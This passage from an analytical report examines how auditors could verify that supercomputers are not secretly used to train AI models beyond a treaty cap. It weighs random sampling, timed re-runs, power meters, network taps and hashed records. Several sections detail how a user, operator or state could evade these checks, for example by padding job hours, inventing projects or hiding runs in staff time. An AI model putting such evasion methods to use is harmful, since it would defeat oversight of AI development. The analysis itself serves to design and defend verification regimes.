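The formula is reliable only if each draw has an independent chance of success. That is a reasonable assumption for a careless user, who might leave model files in one folder and not in another, but a poor one for a state that has built a complete disguise. A disguise that fools the auditor once will probably do so every time. If there is a 50% chance that it is good enough, the chance of catching it stays at 50% whether the auditor makes ten draws or ten thousand. Extra draws help the auditor find something small in a large log, but detecting a good forgery requires a better check.

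Honest records can also set off alarms. If 1% of honest node-hours look wrong at first, a year's 450 draws will produce four or five false alarms on average, and the chance of a year with none is about 1%. The parties should agree beforehand how to handle alarms.

Baker and colleagues suggest that an auditor respond to ambiguous findings in stages. The auditor first asks for clarification, perhaps through a standing commission like those used in arms-control treaties. If that doesn't settle the matter, the auditor samples the suspicious project more heavily, then asks for more intrusive access, and in extreme cases demands that the machine stop while the investigation continues. Stopping a research machine would also delay every scientist in the queue, so the parties would probably want to reserve that step for strong evidence. Cankaya adds that they should test the system beforehand to learn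 what its usual false alarms look like, so that a cheater can't pass off every anomaly as a malfunction.

### From a node-hour to a result

Suppose the auditor randomly selects a 2,000-node job logged under a chemistry project. The auditor first checks that the project exists and had computing time left in its allocation, then asks the project's leader which milestone the job belonged to. If the milestone was a simulation of a catalyst, the auditor should find an input file describing the catalyst, a program that can simulate it, and output dated to the night the job ran.

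The program is the hardest part to check, because an ordinary usage record doesn't name it. With a small change, the scheduler could save a digital fingerprint of each program when it starts. But many scientists run their work through general tools such as Python, whose fingerprint is the same whether the script simulates a catalyst or trains a language model, so the operator would also have to keep the script and its libraries.

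A specialist with access to the code could look for signs of training. Baker and colleagues describe checking that declared training code has the expected structure, in which the program measures the model's error, calculates how each parameter contributed to it and adjusts the parameters. An auditor of scientific work could look for the same structure in code that supposedly does no training. Honest projects that train small models to speed up a simulation would also contain this structure, so the auditor would need to ask about the model's size.

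Tracing should catch crude lies nearly every time. Someone who trained a language model under the chemistry project would need to produce a simulation and wouldn't have one, although a careful cheater would prepare one in advance.

### Re-running part of a job

The auditor can test whether prepared output is real by repeating some of the calculation. Long simulations usually save copies of their state, called checkpoints, so that they can restart after a failure. Baker and colleagues suggest choosing two adjacent checkpoints at random, running the program from the first and comparing the result with the second. If a project screens thousands of possible drugs separately, the auditor can repeat a random sample of the screenings.

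The auditor should also time the re-run. A dishonest project could do all its promised science in 400,000 node-hours, record it as taking a million, and train a model with the other 600,000. Its papers would be genuine and its checkpoints would match, but the padding would be obvious if the auditor found that a segment takes 40% of the time recorded for it. Baker and colleagues warn that a cheater might respond by submitting code with useless extra operations, which they consider the hardest version of the trick to counter.

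Scientific programs have some properties that make re-running awkward:

- **The answers may not match exactly.** Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. In simulations of weather or molecules, those small differences grow quickly. An auditor would do better to compare short segments, or averages over longer ones.
- **The checkpoints can be enormous.** If the AbacusAurora cosmology project saved a position and a velocity for each of its 35 trillion particles as six 4-byte numbers, one checkpoint would take about 840 terabytes. Storing records for a chatbot is trivial by comparison, which Baker and colleagues put at around 0.01% of the cost of running the model.
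- **Large jobs need large machines.** About half of Frontier's available node-hours in 2024 went to jobs that used at least a fifth of its nodes. Of 450 draws, about 225 would therefore land in such jobs, and repeating one hour of each would take more than 420,000 node-hours. That is most of what a forbidden run needs. Ten minutes of each would take about 70,000, which is easier to defend to the scientists who lose the time.

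It is also unclear where to do the re-runs. No foreign auditor is likely to own a second Frontier, so the large ones would have to use the operator's machine. Cankaya partly solves this for AI work by giving the untrusted machine the inputs but not the expected answer. However, a supercomputer operator would often have the answer stored already. The auditor could make a stored answer useless by changing the input slightly, for example by raising the temperature in the simulation by a degree. That would test only whether the program works and how long it takes. To test the original output, the auditor would still need to re-run the unaltered segment.

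### Power and network measurements

Electricity meters are most useful for hours when the log lists no job. Baker and colleagues propose metering the supply to each server and protecting the meters with tamper-evident packaging and cameras. If a supposedly idle node used as much power as a busy one, the auditor would have good reason to investigate. Complete meter readings would cover all idle and outage time, so the auditor could limit the draws to time that jobs used. About 390 draws would then be enough for a run at the cap.

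The power meters have to be close to the nodes. Sixty-four hidden nodes could finish such a run in a year, but they are less than 1% of Frontier, and their power use would be too small to notice in a reading for the whole building. A meter on each cabinet would expose them if they were all in one cabinet. If the operator used one node in each of 64 cabinets, the auditor would need a meter on every node or small group of nodes. The auditor would also have to look for extra cables and unmetered generators.

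An auditor can learn much less from a meter about what a busy node is doing. Baker and colleagues note that an AI chip may achieve anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of its peak speed, and that there is no simple way to work out its rate of computation from its power use. In a demonstration that Cankaya describes, an AI inspector used readings such as power, memory use and temperature to tell training a model from running one, but according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, such classification is likely to be difficult against a state.

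Network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable, could give the auditor evidence about the content of the work. Cankaya would put them on the links between a group of servers and the outside world. For a chatbot service, the group can be a few hundred chips, and the taps copy the questions and answers. For training, he says, either the group must be the whole cluster or the taps must handle the much heavier traffic inside it.

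A supercomputer would need the larger boundary, since one job may use the whole machine. Taps there would capture the training text going in and the model coming out, but neither would be large enough to stand out. A 70-billion-parameter model trained up to MIRI's cap would need about 2.4 trillion tokens, or roughly 10 terabytes of text at four bytes each. That is about an eightieth of the size of one AbacusAurora checkpoint. The auditor would therefore have to open samples of the traffic, but thousands of users log in to these machines remotely over encrypted connections. Cankaya lists as an open question how much of the outgoing traffic an operator could explain, even for an AI cluster.

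### Fixing the records in advance

Most of these checks are weak if the operator can write the records after seeing which hours the auditor chose. To address this, Cankaya separates collecting evidence from examining it. His taps turn the traffic into hashes, short strings of characters that change completely if anyone alters the original. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the data behind them. An operator who can't, or whose data doesn't match, fails the check outright.

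The same method would work for a supercomputer's ordinary records. Every night the operator could send the auditor hashes of the job log, the proposals, the programs that ran and the latest checkpoints. This needs no new hardware and reveals nothing confidential. Users could also get a signed receipt for each job, which would let them prove when it ended. Without receipts, an operator might log a 5,000-node job as ending at eight in the evening when it ended at six, and use the nodes itself for those two hours. Fifty-six such evenings would provide enough computing time for a run at the cap.

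Oak Ridge or the Shenzhen centre could start depositing hashes of its records now, giving future inspectors records that predate any treaty. But a hash proves only that a record existed on a certain date and has not changed since, so it would not reveal an entry that was false when the operator wrote it.

The more ambitious systems would take longer to develop. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. One of their schemes needs special verification hardware in each data centre and a separate data centre that both sides have checked.

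Some of the tools an outside auditor would need already exist. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, uses 60 devices to tap, timestamp and capture its network traffic. Cankaya has reproduced the output of a 4-billion-parameter language model exactly by simulating the original chip's rounding. Another group produced a cryptographic proof that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens correctly, without revealing the model's parameters. The proof took 803 seconds on one GPU.

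The complete system exists only as a design. Nobody has built the hardwired traffic filter in Cankaya's design, and engineers are still finding out whether passive taps work at the speeds of modern AI networks.

All three examples come from finance or language models, so none shows that the methods work for a climate model or a nuclear reactor simulation. Language models are relatively easy to check because most perform the same few operations in the same order. A supercomputer runs hundreds of programs, some decades old, and someone would have to make each one repeatable. Cryptographic proofs are a particularly poor fit at present because they work with whole numbers and most simulations don't. For open science, showing the auditor the data would usually be simpler.

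### What the audit would cost

Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security, in which a state believes that the openness needed to prove its compliance makes it less safe. Open research, such as Oak Ridge's category 1 projects, avoids much of this trade-off. The project leaders mainly need assurance that the auditor won't publish their results first.

Projects involving company secrets, health records or export-controlled technology are harder to check because a foreign auditor may have no legal right to see the code. Cankaya proposes a sealed room in the operator's building, perhaps as small as three racks of servers, with separate computers trusted by the operator's side, the verifier's side and a third party. All the computers process the same data, and only a result they all produce, such as "consistent", leaves the room. Three racks might be enough to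 repeat a sample from a drug screening, but not a job that filled a fifth of Frontier.

An easier option would be to limit how much time the closed projects get. If together they used less than 280,000 node-hours on Frontier, half of what a run at the cap needs, the auditor could leave them closed and still have a margin for hours hidden elsewhere. But that is only 0.3% of the machine's year, and the project to train a language model on American veterans' health records has 700,000 node-hours by itself. Many closed projects would have to move to another machine, which would then also need monitoring.

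There are no published estimates of the staff time. If tracing one draw took an auditor a full day, 450 draws would keep two people busy for a year, and the operator's staff would spend time on each one too. The burden on scientists would be smaller. INCITE has about half of Frontier's available time, so each of 50 projects would face four or five draws a year. The re-runs and the meters would probably cost far more than the paperwork. Cankaya thinks governments and companies will accept verification equipment only if it costs less than 10% as much as the machines it monitors, and preferably less than 1%.

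### How each check fares against each deceiver

The ratings in the table apply if the auditor guards the meters and taps and the operator sends its hashes every night. They are rough judgements, since nobody has tested most of these checks on a supercomputer.

| Check | Dishonest user | Dishonest operator | Dishonest state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node count | Not relevant | Strong | Strong at declared sites |
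| Node-hour balance with independent meters | Weak, since the user's hours are in the log | Strong for idle time and outages | Strong for idle time and outages |
| Random draws traced through the records | Strong | Moderate, with help from outside project leaders | Weak if the project is an invention |
| Re-running, with timing | Strong | Moderate to strong | Moderate, and probably the best test of a fictitious project |
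| Network taps | Moderate | Moderate | Untested |
| Hashes and job receipts | Little needed | Strong against later changes | Strong against later changes, useless against prepared lies |
| Interviews with outside users | Moderate | Strong if their hours are missing | Depends on who they are |

A dishonest user is the easiest to catch. For a run at the cap, an auditor could probably do it with a few hundred draws and ordinary tracing.

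An operator trying to hide a run would probably do best to record it as staff or vendor time. The meters would expose a run hidden in idle time, and an outside project leader might notice one charged to a real project. An auditor should therefore sample staff and vendor hours more heavily and re-run a larger share of them.

A state can do everything the operator can and also invent the project. It could commission a proposal from a loyal laboratory, run a real but smaller simulation to produce the checkpoints, and log the hours spent on other work as part of that simulation. Every document would exist before the job started, so the hashes would match. Timed re-runs are the main defence, and they depend on the auditor getting the real program. If the state doesn't have to commit to its records in advance, it can do all of this after the auditor announces a visit, and the documents would then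 be very weak evidence. None of these checks would find a machine that the state had never declared.

### Are outsiders too expensive to fake?

A defender of allocation records could reply that this overestimates the state's ability to fake them. Frontier's users come from many countries, foreign scientists sit on INCITE's panels, and the results appear in journals that the US government doesn't control. To fake all that, the state would need hundreds of accomplices, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues make a similar argument about AI services with many small customers. They would let these customers vouch for their own data, because an impractical number of them would have to collude to hide a large violation, and they would check a sample of identities to confirm that the customers are real.

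The argument is convincing against a state that wants to fake most of a machine's work. If China published a list of 500 LineShine projects, with foreign partners in half of them, it would be very hard to invent the whole list. But the median INCITE award on Frontier is larger than a run at the cap, so one false project of ordinary size could hide the run while all the others were genuine. A chemist in Paris can confirm that she received her node-hours and used them for her research, but she can't confirm what other projects did with theirs.

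Allocation reviewers and journal referees don't close this gap either, because the reviewers see only the plan and the referees rarely have a reason to ask how many node-hours the research used.

The cheater could also split the run among smaller projects. At the average size of Frontier's discretionary awards, a run at the cap would use all the time of about 20 projects. That would involve many more people, and outsiders would be a real obstacle if they led most of the projects. The state would do better to use projects led by its own employees. In 2024, discretionary projects led by Oak Ridge staff used roughly 2.6 million node-hours, enough for more than four such runs.

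Outside members would be most useful if the auditor knew which projects had them. Every project large enough to hide a run could name at least one member who is employed in another country, has their own login and receives the full output. The auditor would interview these members privately. Baker and colleagues recommend routine visits of equal length for everyone, so that nobody can tell who reported something. The auditor would do more of the re-runs on projects without such a member, including those run by the operator's own staff.
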